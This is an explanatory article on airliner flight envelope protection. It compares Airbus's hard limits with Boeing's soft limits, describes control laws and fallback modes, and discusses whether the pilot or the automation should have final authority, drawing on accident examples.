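# Flight envelope protection and who has the last word, the pilot or the automation

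## What is a flight envelope, and why do computers guard it?

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, angle of attack, load factor and attitude within which a crew can fly it safely. Outside that range, the wing may lose lift, the controls may stop responding as the pilot expects, or the structure may fail. Flight envelope protection is the part of the control system that prevents or discourages a pilot from leaving the envelope. Airbus brought full protection to airliners with the A320 in 1988, and it now counts Boeing's 777 and 787, Embraer's E-Jets and the Sukhoi Superjet among the other types that have envelope protection. The designs differ on whether a pilot can deliberately exceed a limit, which pilots and engineers still argue about.

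### The edges of the envelope

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, the angle between the fuselage and the horizon. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack because it meets the air from below. Lift increases with angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the airflow over the wing breaks up and lift falls, which is called a stall. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In its report on Qantas Flight 72, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, gives the Airbus A330's typical angle of attack as 1 to 10 degrees over a whole flight and about 2 to 3 degrees in cruise.

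The standard lift equation shows why speed alone does not settle whether a wing stalls:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho V^2 S\, C_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the air density, $V$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ the lift coefficient, which rises with angle of attack until the wing stalls. An aircraft that slows down needs a larger angle of attack to hold itself up. So does an aircraft whose pilot pulls up sharply, because the wing must then produce more lift than the aircraft weighs. A wing can therefore stall at a speed that would be safe in level flight.

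Load factor, $n = L/W$, is lift divided by weight, and pilots state it in g. Level flight is 1 g. The design limit for an airliner with its flaps up is 2.5 g, and US rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times that load, about 3.8 g, without failing. Rogers (1999) calculated in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, that an A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds and pulls 2.5 g loads its structure as if it weighed 424,375 pounds. Stalling speed also increases with the square root of $n$, so at 2.5 g the wing stalls at nearly 1.6 times its level-flight stalling speed.

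Overspeed, the danger at the fast end of the envelope, can make an aircraft hard to control and put heavy air loads on its structure. The A330's maximum operating speed is 330 knots. At high altitude, the limit is a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. As an aircraft climbs, its lowest and highest safe speeds get closer, until only a narrow band separates the shaking that comes before a stall from the shaking caused by too much speed. Pilots used to call that region the "coffin corner", and airliners cruise near it to save fuel.

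Bank angle matters because a banked wing uses part of its lift to turn the aircraft. To hold height in a steady turn at bank angle $\varphi$, the wing must produce a load factor of $1/\cos\varphi$, which is 1.4 g at 45 degrees of bank, 2 g at 60 degrees, and the full 2.5 g at about 66 degrees. Trainers long treated an unintended bank of more than 45 degrees as an upset, along with pitch above 25 degrees nose-up or below 10 degrees nose-down. ICAO's *Airplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training Aid* (2017), which the UN's civil aviation agency wrote with Airbus, Boeing and three other manufacturers, dropped those thresholds. An upset now begins as soon as the aircraft deviates from what its pilots intend. The manufacturers made the change because crews who practised recovery only from beyond the fixed numbers learned little about stopping the deviation early.

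### Elevator and stabilizer

A pilot controls angle of attack mainly through the horizontal tail, which has two moving parts. The elevators, which are flaps along its rear edge, move fast to make short corrections. On most airliners the stabilizer, which is the tailplane itself, can tilt slowly so that the aircraft holds its pitch without a constant elevator deflection. Pilots call this stabilizer trim. On the A330 the flight control computers normally do the trimming, but the crew can always take over with wheels on the centre pedestal.

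Trim is slow, but it can overpower the elevator, and the reason is size. The elevator is only the rear part of the surface, so a degree of elevator changes the tail's lift by less than a degree of the whole stabilizer. The tail's effect on pitch is roughly proportional to

$$i + \tau\,\delta$$

where $i$ is the stabilizer angle, $\delta$ the elevator angle and $\tau$ a number below 1. Take $\tau = 0.5$ as a round figure. The A330's elevators travel 15 degrees in the nose-down direction, which is then worth 7.5 degrees of stabilizer. The stabilizer travels up to 14 degrees nose-up. If it ran 8 degrees too far in that direction, a pilot holding full nose-down elevator would still be losing.

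Whether the elevators can overcome a mistrimmed stabilizer depends on the travel that designers choose for each surface. The A330's elevators have a much larger margin against a nose-down stabilizer than against a nose-up one, since they move 30 degrees nose-up and the stabilizer goes only 2 degrees past neutral nose-down. On aircraft with a larger nose-down trim range, the stabilizer can overpower the elevators. A mistrimmed stabilizer is also easy to miss at first, because the elevator masks the error until it runs out of travel or, where the pilot feels the load through a control column, until the pilot runs out of strength.

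### Warnings a pilot could override

Before computers stood between the pilot and the control surfaces, designers could only warn the pilot or add force to the controls. The stick shaker vibrates the control column when the angle of attack nears the critical value, and lights, horns and rising control forces mark other limits. Rogers points out that a pilot can ignore or overpower almost all of these devices, which is why many pilots think conventional aircraft leave them most in control, though these aircraft also protect them least.

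Unlike devices that only warn the crew, a stick pusher drives the control column forward to lower the nose. Manufacturers fit it to aircraft that behave badly in a stall. A fault can also trigger the pusher, an early version of a problem that fly-by-wire later made widespread. Some older designs gave the crew no way to switch it off, so pilots had to hold the column back against it with great force. Later designs let the crew disconnect it. On the Embraer EMB-145, one button on the control yoke disconnects the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together, and the Canadair CRJ has a switch beside the captain's knee.

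Warnings also come late, and pilots have little else to go on. Most airliners do not show the crew angle of attack, and few have a g meter, so pilots usually cannot see two of the quantities that define the envelope. In a dive towards the ground, they have to guess how hard to pull, and Rogers notes that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay the recovery or make it too gentle.

### How fly-by-wire makes a limit possible

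In a conventional aircraft, cables, pulleys and rods connect the control column to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces, so when the pilot pulls the column, the elevator follows. Fly-by-wire replaces this mechanical link with electrical signals. A computer combines the signal from the pilot's stick or column with data on the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack, then uses a rule called a control law to calculate a position for each surface. It sends the orders to the actuators, senses how the surfaces respond and corrects them.

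Engineers wanted fly-by-wire partly to save weight, as Airbus (2022) notes, and military aircraft and Concorde had it before the A320. For protection, the important step is sending the pilot's input to a computer, which can compare it with the aircraft's state and carry out only part of it. For example, if the pilot pulls the stick fully back at a speed where an A320's wing could produce more than 2.5 g, the software reduces the elevator deflection to keep the load factor at that limit. Cables alone could not do this because they cannot measure load factor.

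Envelope protection also makes the aircraft dependent on its sensor data. On the A330, three air data inertial reference units, or ADIRUs, supply the computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and attitude. If the control law receives a false angle of attack that is too high, stall protection will push the nose down even though the aircraft is nowhere near a stall. Engineers call this a false activation. Airbus's designers allowed for failures by giving the computers less protective control laws to fall back on, down to direct law, in which the surfaces simply follow the stick with no protection. This fallback depends on the computers detecting the failure.

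### Why Airbus put limits on the A320

Airbus's earlier widebodies, the A300 and A310, had control columns, but their secondary controls already used electrical signals. According to *You have control*, a magazine history of the A320, Bernard Ziegler, son of Airbus's first president, often gets the credit for bringing fly-by-wire to subsonic airliners. Digital computers let Airbus extend protection to all the critical limits at once, and the A320 entered service with this protection in 1988.

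Airbus wanted to prevent loss of control in flight, a significant, unintended departure from the intended flight path, often after an upset. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airplane Flying Handbook* ranks it as the leading cause of fatal accidents in commercial aviation worldwide. Airbus gives two situations in which protection helps. A crew that has lost track of what the aircraft is doing may make the wrong inputs, and the limits contain the mistake. A crew that must avoid something suddenly may need to make large inputs at once, and the limits let the pilot pull as hard as possible without having to judge where the edge of the envelope is.

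The accident record since then is favourable, though the figures come from a manufacturer, Airbus. Its *Accident Rates*, which runs to the end of 2025, compares the fourth generation of jets, which have fly-by-wire and envelope protection, with the third, which already had electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower, and its rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroyed the aircraft is 89% lower. Fourth-generation jets have made more than 293 million flights and had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last ten years of the record.

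A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the generations differ in more than their control laws. Newer aircraft also have other newer systems and may fly for different airlines on different routes. Airbus also counts the Boeing 777 and 787 as fourth-generation aircraft, and their pilots can push through the limits. The figures are therefore evidence for envelope protection in general, but not for preferring limits that the pilot cannot cross.

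### Hard limits, soft limits and final authority

Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed with the flight controls while the protection is active. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft use soft limits, which the system signals and resists but the pilot can exceed by using more force. According to Aviation Today (1999), an Airbus pilot cannot go beyond 2.5 g, although the structure has a 50% margin above that, while a 777 pilot who nears a threshold gets warnings and heavier controls. Each design reflects a judgement about whether the pilot or the automation is more likely to be wrong at the edge of the envelope.

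Speed makes that judgement harder. The A330's flight control computers check the three angle-of-attack values every 40 milliseconds, or 25 times a second. A person needs seconds to notice that something is wrong, work out whether the aircraft or its instruments are at fault, and act. When an ADIRU on a Qantas A330 began to send false data in December 2008, the crew had a new procedure for that fault, but they still took 28 seconds to shut off the faulty air data. The computers ran about 700 rounds of checks in that time. This speed lets a protection respond to a stall before the pilot feels it, but it also means a false activation can be over before the pilot understands what is happening.

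US federal rule 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. But a pilot can have this legal authority without the practical power to overrule the automation. Rogers argued that the two must go together, because a designer who locks the pilot out is claiming to have foreseen every situation. His example was an A320 that landed in Warsaw in September 1993 and hydroplaned on the wet runway, with too little weight on its wheels for the computers to register a landing. The logic kept reverse thrust locked out, the pilots had no override, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

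But the pilot who most needs protection may be the one most confident in a wrong input, and an override lets that pilot make the mistake. Designers must therefore weigh the risk that a protection acts when it should not against the risk that a pilot overrides a correct limit. They must decide whose command should move the control surfaces when the pilot and the computer conflict and there are only seconds to settle it, and whether the answer should be the same for every limit, failure and height above the ground.

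## How do Airbus's hard limits work?

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners apply their limits through normal law, the control law in force unless something fails. Each pilot has a sidestick, a short handle beside the seat, in place of a control column. The pilot uses it to order a manoeuvre rather than a control-surface position, and a hard limit caps the manoeuvre the pilot can order.

### What the pilot orders with the stick

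In pitch, the pilot orders a load factor proportional to how far they move the stick, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online encyclopedia of aviation safety. The computers compare the order with the load factor that the sensors measure and move the elevators until the two match. They also trim the stabilizer automatically. With the stick centred and the wings level, the order is 1 g. According to Airbus' *Flight Crew Training Manual* (2007) for the A330 and A340, the aircraft then keeps its flight path even if its speed changes.

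A conventional aircraft that slows down tends to lower its nose unless the pilot pulls or trims, so the pilot feels the loss of speed through the column. An Airbus in normal law keeps its path as it slows by raising its angle of attack and trimming, and the stick does not move. A distracted crew therefore loses a cue that speed is falling, which is one reason the design needs strong protection at low speed.

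The nose moves faster at low speed than at high speed for the same order. The rate at which the flight path curves upward is roughly

$$q \approx \frac{g\,(n-1)}{V}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, $n$ the load factor and $V$ the speed. An order of 1.5 g raises the nose about 4 degrees a second at 140 knots, but less than 2 degrees a second at 300 knots. Pilots therefore notice mainly the pitch rate when they fly slowly and mainly the g when they fly fast.

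In roll, the pilot uses the stick to order a roll rate. Centring the stick orders a rate of zero, so the aircraft keeps its current bank, up to 33 degrees. To bank more steeply, the pilot has to hold the stick to the side, and if the pilot lets go, the computers roll the aircraft back to 33 degrees. Full sideways stick takes it to 67 degrees and no further, according to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide from the flight simulator project FlyByWire.

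These rules hold from take-off until the last 100 feet of the approach, when a flare mode replaces them. According to the Airbus training text reproduced in Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, the elevators then follow the stick directly and automatic trimming stops. The computers also add a slight nose-down command, so the pilot has to pull back gradually to land, as in a conventional aircraft.

### The limits and their values

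Rogers listed the A330's limits in 1999. The last column of the table describes what a pilot who keeps pushing or pulling will find.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps up | +2.5 g to −1 g | More stick brings no more g |
| Load factor, flaps out | +2 g to 0 g | More stick brings no more g |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose-up to 15 degrees nose-down | The nose stops moving |
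| Bank | 67 degrees | The roll stops |
| Speed | 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above the maximum operating speed | The speed settles, even with the stick fully forward |

*A320 Protections* (AF330, 2015), a post on a pilots' forum, reproduces the passage on load factor and pitch from Airbus's A320 manual, which gives the same g limits and the same limit of 15 degrees nose-down. The nose-up limit is 30 degrees at most. It falls gradually to 25 degrees at low speed, and with the flaps fully extended it starts at 25 degrees and falls to 20. The computers permit less nose-up pitch at lower speeds because an aircraft loses speed quickly in a steep climb.

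The bank limit follows from the load factor limit, since 67 degrees is about the steepest bank at which an aircraft with its flaps up can hold its altitude without exceeding 2.5 g. With the flaps out, the 2 g limit lowers that angle to 60 degrees. At steeper banks, the aircraft descends even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back.

Overspeed protection has to counteract the pilot's order. On the A330, the final limit is about 346 knots, or Mach 0.90 at high altitude, according to Rogers. Holding the stick fully forward would otherwise keep steepening the dive. The computers add a nose-up order, so the aircraft stops accelerating even while the pilot holds the stick forward.

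### How the angle-of-attack protection works

Stall protection has priority over all other protections, according to the training notes *A320 flight control laws*. It works in stages as the angle of attack increases.

Protection begins at an angle of attack that pilots call alpha prot. With the stick, the pilot orders a load factor below this angle and an angle of attack above it. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers bring the aircraft back to alpha prot and hold it there. Automatic trimming also stops at alpha prot. Otherwise the stabilizer would keep tilting nose-up as the aircraft slowed, and the elevators would have to work against it during a recovery.

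If the pilot keeps pulling, the aircraft reaches alpha floor, the angle of attack at which the engines automatically increase to go-around thrust. This is the high power setting crews use to abandon a landing. The FAA describes the same function on the A321neo XLR, a long-range version of the A320 family. On the A320, the threshold depends on the flap setting, according to manual passages in *ALPHA PROT/FLOOR/MAX*, a thread on another pilots' forum.

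Pulling the stick fully back commands alpha max, the largest angle of attack that normal law permits. Alpha max is smaller than the angle at which the wing stalls, so the aircraft still flies and responds to the controls. Crews should fly at such angles only briefly, when they need maximum lift, such as when escaping windshear or terrain.

An aircraft protected from stalling can still descend into the ground. If the engines are at idle when the angle of attack reaches alpha prot, the aircraft cannot hold its height, so the computers lower the nose and it descends to keep its speed. Alpha floor exists because only thrust can stop this descent.

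The A320 marks alpha prot and alpha max as speeds on the crew's speed scale. These marks can mislead because one set of computers calculates them only for display, while another triggers the protection based on the angle of attack itself. The marks therefore give pilots an estimate of when the protection will start.

### What happens when a pilot pulls fully back

Suppose an A320 with its flaps up can just support its weight at 160 knots when its wing is at alpha max. This is a round figure, and the real one depends on weight. By the lift equation, the largest load factor that the wing can produce within the angle-of-attack limit is

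$$n = \left(\frac{V}{160}\right)^2$$

Full back stick gives the pilot either this value or 2.5 g, whichever is lower.

| Speed | Load factor available at alpha max | What stops the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 3.5 g | The load factor limit, at 2.5 g |
| 253 knots | 2.5 g | Both limits together |
| 200 knots | 1.6 g | Alpha max |
| 160 knots | 1 g | Alpha max, with no lift to spare |

Suppose the pilot gets a terrain warning at 300 knots, pulls fully back, and forgets to advance the thrust levers. The computers hold the load factor at 2.5 g, and the nose rises at about 5.5 degrees a second. After five or six seconds the aircraft reaches 30 degrees nose-up and the pitch limit stops the nose, although the stick is still fully back.

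The aircraft then loses speed in the steep climb, and the pitch limit starts to fall towards 25 degrees. As the aircraft slows, its angle of attack rises past alpha prot. From then on, holding the stick fully back commands alpha max, and alpha floor sets go-around thrust. If that thrust cannot sustain the climb, the aircraft slows to about 160 knots, where the wing at alpha max can only just support the weight. The computers then lower the nose to keep the angle of attack from increasing, and the climb flattens. Three limits have taken effect in turn while the pilot held the stick fully back.

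On an approach, a pilot pulling back reaches the angle-of-attack limit before the load-factor limit. If the wing with its flaps out supports the aircraft's weight at 110 knots at alpha max, a full pull at 140 knots can produce only about 1.6 g, which is below the 2 g limit.

### High altitude and false angles

The example ignores Mach number, which matters in cruise. When a large aircraft with its flaps up increases its angle of attack at high altitude, the airflow shakes the structure more and more until the shaking deters the crew from going further. Airbus treats that point as the limit of the flight envelope, and the angle at which it occurs decreases as Mach number increases. According to Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023), test crews first find the limit in direct law, then fly manoeuvres up to full back stick in normal law to adjust the protection.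 At high Mach, the largest angle that a line pilot can reach produces only mild shaking.

Because the permitted angle of attack shrinks as Mach number rises, a stuck sensor can trigger the protection. EASA (2014), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, described an A321 on which two angle-of-attack probes became blocked in a climb. A blocked probe keeps sending nearly the same value as the aircraft accelerates, until the threshold falls to that value and the computers push the nose down. The crew regained control and landed safely. EASA warned that in the worst case the pilot could not stop the nose-down order even with full back stick, because that only commands alpha max, and a false reading can be above alpha max too.

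### When an aircraft loses normal law

Airbus designed the protections to survive any single failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The computers then fall back to alternate law. On the A320, this happens when the aircraft loses two of its three air data sources, loses both flight augmentation computers (which damp its side-to-side swings), or has a double engine failure that leaves only emergency electrical power.

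Ice on an aircraft's nose can disturb the air that reaches the speed probes and make their readings disagree. Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety first* (2018), describes an A320 that dropped to alternate law as it lifted off because ridges of ice had formed on its nose.

In alternate law, the pilot still orders a load factor in pitch, and the g limit stays. The firm limits on angle of attack and pitch disappear, so the pilot can stall the aircraft. After some failures, the computers still add a gentle nose-down order at low speed, a soft limit that the pilot can override. After others, the crew has only a stall warning. In roll, an A320's control surfaces follow the stick directly and the bank limit disappears, according to FlyByWire. The A330 has two grades of alternate law, ALT 1 and ALT 2, and ALT 2 removes more.

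The autopilot may also disconnect near the edge of the flight envelope. With the A330 software described in Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2026), the autopilot disconnects in alternate law if the aircraft slows to 10 knots below the lowest speed that crews can normally select, exceeds its maximum operating speed by 6 knots, or triggers a stall warning. The pilot then takes over an aircraft that is already too slow or too fast and has lost most of its protections.

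Direct law removes the remaining protections and automatic trim, so the crew must trim the stabilizer by hand. An A320 enters it if all three inertial reference units fail. If the aircraft is already in alternate law, its pitch control changes to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear, so the pilot loses automatic trim shortly before landing. If direct law is lost too, the pilots use a mechanical backup, keeping the aircraft steady with the rudder and trim wheel while they try to restore the computers, according to Airways, a trade magazine.

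Severe turbulence or a failure can also throw an aircraft far outside the envelope, where the normal limits might hinder a recovery. An abnormal attitude law covers this case. According to The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, it engages when, for example, the aircraft banks more than 125 degrees or pitches more than 50 degrees up or 30 degrees down. It keeps only the load factor limit, and the aircraft does not return to normal law for the rest of the flight.

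Pilots have no ordinary switch to select direct law. Rogers found no approved or obvious way for an A330 pilot to override the protections. A crew can force the aircraft out of normal law by switching off air data units, which became the emergency remedy for false angle-of-attack readings. But that method makes the computers register a failure, and the crew must know which units to switch off.

### What Airbus has added to alternate law since 2020

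Airbus first developed stronger fallbacks for the A350 and says it has been adding them to its other fly-by-wire aircraft since 2020. The most important for preventing stalls is a pitch limit in alternate law, which works only with the flaps and slats retracted. Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes two pitch angles that change with altitude. One is the highest the aircraft will hold with the stick centred, and the other is the highest the pilot can reach with the stick held back.

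This pitch limit is weaker than the angle-of-attack protection it partly replaces, because an aircraft that sinks fast enough can stall with its nose well below any pitch limit. Airbus claims only that the limit delays a stall when a pilot keeps pulling back. But the limit can still work when ice has blocked the outside probes, because the inertial units measure pitch without them.

Airbus has also added an alert that calls out "BANK BANK" above 45 degrees of bank in alternate and direct law. An A320-family aircraft still goes into alternate law if it loses both flight augmentation computers, but updated aircraft keep the protections of normal law. These protections may work less well without the damping the computers provide. Another update lets the A330-900's autopilot stay engaged when the aircraft has no air data. The autopilot then holds level flight and heading while the automatic thrust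 system keeps the engines at a suitable setting.

Airlines have been slow to install the pitch limit. According to Airbus's *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), 20% of the A320 family had it by February 2026, no A330 did, and Airbus was still developing a version for the A380. Most Airbus crews who lose normal law therefore have no firm limit on pitch. The limit is rarely needed, as there is about one significant upset every two years across Airbus aircraft, according to the company's data.

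### Why Airbus made the limits firm

Airbus argues that a pilot who cannot overstep a limit can go straight to it. According to its training manual, the protections give the pilot full authority to get the most from the aircraft, allow instinctive reactions in an emergency, and make the pilot less likely to overcontrol or overstress the aircraft. Airbus (2005) explains in a slide that the aircraft stays inside the normal envelope when the stick is released and flies at the maximum safe limit when the stick is against its stops.

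Hard limits make it simpler to escape from terrain. Rogers writes that the pilot of a conventional aircraft must raise the nose at about 3 degrees a second, to avoid a stall or an overstress, until it is 15 to 20 degrees up. The pilot must then hold the aircraft on the edge of the stick-shaker stall warning while the speed and the control forces keep changing, which Rogers calls quite difficult. Airbus's procedure is to pull the stick fully back, hold it there and select go-around thrust. The speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, retract automatically. Because the limits are firm, the pilot has no reason to pull less than fully. Rogers's committee tested the manoeuvre in flight.

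Airbus may also have had less choice than this argument implies. A soft limit makes the control heavier as the pilot nears the edge of the flight envelope. Rogers cites unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan suggesting that this works poorly on controls that move only a short distance, such as a sidestick. If the research is right, the choice of a sidestick favoured hard limits before anyone considered how much authority pilots should have.

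Airbus and its critics also mean different things by authority. Airbus uses "full authority" to mean that the pilot can use the whole envelope at once, while Rogers argues that authority must include leaving the envelope when the alternative is hitting the ground. Hard limits provide only the first kind of authority, since they stop a pilot from exceeding the limits "inadvertently or intentionally" (FAA, 2023).

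The weakness in Airbus's case is that pulling back without hesitation is safe only in normal law. In alternate law, a full pull can stall the aircraft, and a crew is usually in alternate law because something else has already gone wrong. The pilots must then remember limits that the computers have enforced throughout their careers, when the instruments may be unreliable. The newer pitch limit reduces that danger on aircraft that have it.

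## How do Boeing's soft limits work?

The 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, has a control column, wheel and rudder pedals that work like those of the older 747-400. Its computers discourage the pilot from leaving the flight envelope but do not prevent it. In the handbook chapter *Boeing B-777* (2001), Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley calls this "envelope protection" and reserves "envelope limiting" for designs in which the pilot cannot command the aircraft past a set point. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), however, uses "protection" for limits that Airbus aircraft cannot exceed.

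### How the column gets its feel

The 777's column has no mechanical connection to the elevators, so Boeing creates the feel of a conventional aircraft artificially. Sensors turn the column's movement into electrical signals for three primary flight computers. Actuators make the column harder to move as airspeed rises, and others move the column and wheel while the autopilot is flying, so that the pilots can see and feel its inputs. A mechanical link joins the captain's controls to the first officer's, which keeps the two pilots from sending the computers conflicting commands.

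In pitch, Boeing uses a control law called C\*U, pronounced "C-star-U". C\* combines load factor with pitch rate:

$$C^* = (n-1) + \frac{V_c}{g}\,q$$

Here $n$ is the load factor, $q$ the pitch rate, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $V_c$ a constant speed that the designer chooses, often about 240 knots. In a steady pull-up at airspeed $V$, the first term equals $Vq/g$, so the ratio of the first term to the second is $V/V_c$. If $V_c$ is 240 knots, the pitch rate counts for more at 140 knots, and the load factor counts for twice as much as the pitch rate at a cruising speed of 480 knots. Pilots likewise notice pitch rate most at low speed and load factor most at high speed.

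The U stands for speed. According to the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), the law uses speed error as well as pitch rate, acceleration and column position. In simplified form, the computers aim for

$$C^*_{\text{ordered}} = aF + b\,(V - V_{\text{ref}})$$

where $F$ is the pilot's pull on the column, $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the speed for which the pilot has trimmed, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If the aircraft slows below $V_{\text{ref}}$ and the pilot does nothing, the second term becomes negative and the nose drops until the speed returns. To hold a steady path at the lower speed, the pilot has to bring the total to zero, which takes a pull of

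$$F = \frac{b}{a}\,(V_{\text{ref}} - V)$$

The more speed the airplane loses, the harder the pilot must pull. The pilot can therefore feel the speed falling through the wheel, a cue that an Airbus pilot loses in normal law. A 777 pilot who wants to fly slower without pulling uses the trim switches on the wheel. In flight, these change the reference speed $V_{\text{ref}}$ instead of moving the stabilizer directly. The computers respond first with the elevators, then move the stabilizer to take the load off them.

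### What the pilot feels near a stall

Stall protection starts with a lower limit on $V_{\text{ref}}$. The pilot can trim down to a set minimum speed, below which the computers ignore further nose-up trim. To fly slower, the pilot must hold a constant pull on the column, which the computers also make much heavier than the usual rule would.

A quiz for 787 pilots on the training site SmartCockpit describes the newer aircraft similarly. At low altitude, nose-up trim stops at about the minimum manoeuvring speed, shown as the top of an amber band on the crew's speed scale. Below that speed, the pilot has to keep pulling with more than the normal force.

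If the 777 pilot keeps pulling, the stick shaker vibrates the column. A mark on the pitch display, the pitch limit indicator, shows the nose attitude at which the shaker will start, so the pilot can pull up to the mark and hold the aircraft there. If the pilot pulls past the mark, the wing begins to shake the aircraft and then stalls. This takes considerable force, as Rogers points out, but the computers do not stop the pull. His committee's test card for the 777 listed full stalls, one of them in a 30-degree bank, while its card for the A330 listed only approaches to a stall.

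Column force and a stick shaker do not add thrust. The 777's autothrottle can protect against low speed, but not in every mode. This mattered on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a 777 that struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. The autothrottle was in HOLD mode, which does not move the thrust levers, and they stayed at idle during the final approach. According to a presentation by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the pilot monitoring the approach called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and then added go-around thrust. The column was fully back, and the stick shaker was operating.

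By then the crew needed thrust, and a heavier column could only warn them, not add it. Airbus's alpha floor adds thrust automatically based on the angle of attack, even if the crew has not noticed the speed. The NTSB (2014) recommended that Boeing's training manual explain and demonstrate when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection, and that 777 pilots get better training in the autothrottle's modes, but it did not ask Boeing to adopt hard limits.

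### Overspeed, bank and tail strikes

The flight computers prevent the pilot from trimming for a speed above the maximum operating speed. To fly faster than that in a 787, the pilot must push continuously with twice the normal force. Unlike an Airbus in normal law, a Boeing can keep accelerating as long as the pilot pushes hard enough.

In roll, the protection begins at about 35 degrees of bank. An actuator turns the wheel against the pilot, and if the pilot yields, the aircraft rolls back to within 30 degrees. A pilot who overpowers the actuator can still bank as steeply as necessary, and on the 787 turning the wheel all the way always commands the maximum roll. The crew can also turn off the 787's bank protection with the bar that disengages the autopilot.

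Tail-strike protection on the 787 departs from Boeing's idea of informing the pilot by feel. If the computers calculate that the tail is about to hit the runway during take-off or landing, they reduce the elevator deflection, but the pilot feels nothing through the column. The pilot can override the reduction by continuing to pull.

| Situation | What the pilot feels | What it takes to go further |
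|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum trim speed | Nose-up trim stops working and the column gets heavy, then the shaker starts | A harder, constant pull |
| Above the maximum operating speed | Nose-down trim stops working and the column gets heavy | A constant push, at twice the normal force on the 787 |
| Bank beyond about 35 degrees | The wheel turns back towards level | More force than the actuator applies |
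| Tail about to strike the runway (787) | Nothing through the column | Continued pulling |
| More than 2.5 g (777) | The column gets heavier, as in any hard pull, but no warning marks the limit | A harder pull |

### What the 777 leaves unlimited

The 777 gives no signal at 2.5 g, so the last row of the table is not really a soft limit. Rogers also found no hard limits on angle of attack, load factor, pitch rate or pitch angle. He suggested that Boeing add a g warning, either through the feel of the column or with a sound.

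The effect of having no load factor limit is easiest to see at high speed. Take again an aircraft whose wing, at the largest angle of attack that an Airbus would permit, just supports its weight at 160 knots. At 300 knots, an Airbus pilot who pulls fully back gets 2.5 g, and the nose rises at about 5.5 degrees a second. Without the load factor limit, the same wing could produce 3.5 g if the elevators are powerful enough, and the nose would rise at about 9 degrees a second. The pull could reach 3.75 g, the most that the rules require the structure to withstand, at about 310 knots, and 4.8 g at 350 knots. The pilot could therefore pull up more tightly at 300 knots, but could also break the aircraft at slightly higher speeds.

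How much g a 777 can pull depends on its weight and balance. Evans (1999) writes in *Safety in Avionics* that its pilot can pull 5 g to avoid terrain. Rogers says, more cautiously, that the aircraft can exceed 4 g under certain loading conditions.

Boeing's principle of leaving the pilot unrestricted applied to the flight controls but not to thrust, which had a firm limit. An airline that bought the 777-200 with Pratt & Whitney engines chose one of several thrust ratings, and the engine computers held the engines to it. Rogers objected that a crew with the lower rating could not get the extra thrust even in an emergency. He included a United Airlines simulator test in which a 777 met windshear about 550 feet above the ground after take-off. The aircraft lost 380 feet on average with engines modelled at 74,000 pounds of thrust, and 200 feet with engines modelled at 90,000 pounds. With a different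 windshear model, it lost no height with either engine. The test covered few cases, and more thrust can make an aircraft harder to control after an engine failure, so the test does not prove that every crew should have the higher thrust.

On the MD-90, by contrast, McDonnell Douglas let pilots push the throttles through a bar to get more than 30,000 pounds of thrust from engines that airlines had bought with ratings of 25,000 or 28,000 pounds.

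### The switch that disconnects the computers

A 777 pilot can override a protection by applying more force to the controls, without first working out what is wrong. But if a protection keeps acting on false data, the pilot may have to hold that force for a long time. Boeing therefore gave the overhead panel a guarded switch that disconnects all three primary flight computers at once.

The switch puts the aircraft into direct mode, the lowest of three:

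- In normal mode, the primary flight computers calculate every surface command and apply all the protections.
- In secondary mode, the same computers still calculate the commands, but without the envelope protections. The aircraft goes into this mode by itself after certain failures, such as the loss of all air data.
- In direct mode, four simpler units called actuator control electronics take the pilot's inputs straight from the sensors on the controls and move the surfaces accordingly.

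The *Safety Investigation Report MH370 (9M-MRO)*, the official report on the Malaysia Airlines 777 that disappeared in 2014, describes the same three modes. Direct mode also starts automatically if all three primary flight computers fail. If direct mode is lost too, cables still let the crew move two spoiler panels on the wings and trim the stabilizer.

Bartley writes that the aircraft handles much the same in direct mode as in secondary mode. Rogers's committee included a direct-mode landing in its 777 tests, so using the switch does not necessarily leave the crew with a crippled aircraft. The 787 has the same kind of switch, and its crew can turn it back to AUTO to try to restore normal mode. But without the computers, the crew loses every protection, including those that were working properly. The 787's trim switches also go back to moving the stabilizer directly, as on older aircraft.

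Airbus has no equivalent switch, so its crews have to know which air data units to turn off. A Boeing crew still has to decide that the computers are at fault, but it does not have to identify the faulty sensor.

### Why Boeing chose soft limits

Bartley writes that Boeing wanted the 777 to fly in a way "consistent with a pilot's past training and experience". He claims that pilots could move to it from a conventional jet without specialized training in its flight controls, which would be a commercial advantage for airlines with mixed fleets as well as a safety argument. In the summer of 1992, before full-scale development, Boeing tested the approach on a modified 757. The first officer's controls used the 777's control laws, while the captain's kept their mechanical connection. Pilots from Boeing, its customers and the regulators flew the aircraft, and Bartley reports that the 777 later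 handled very much like the modified 757.

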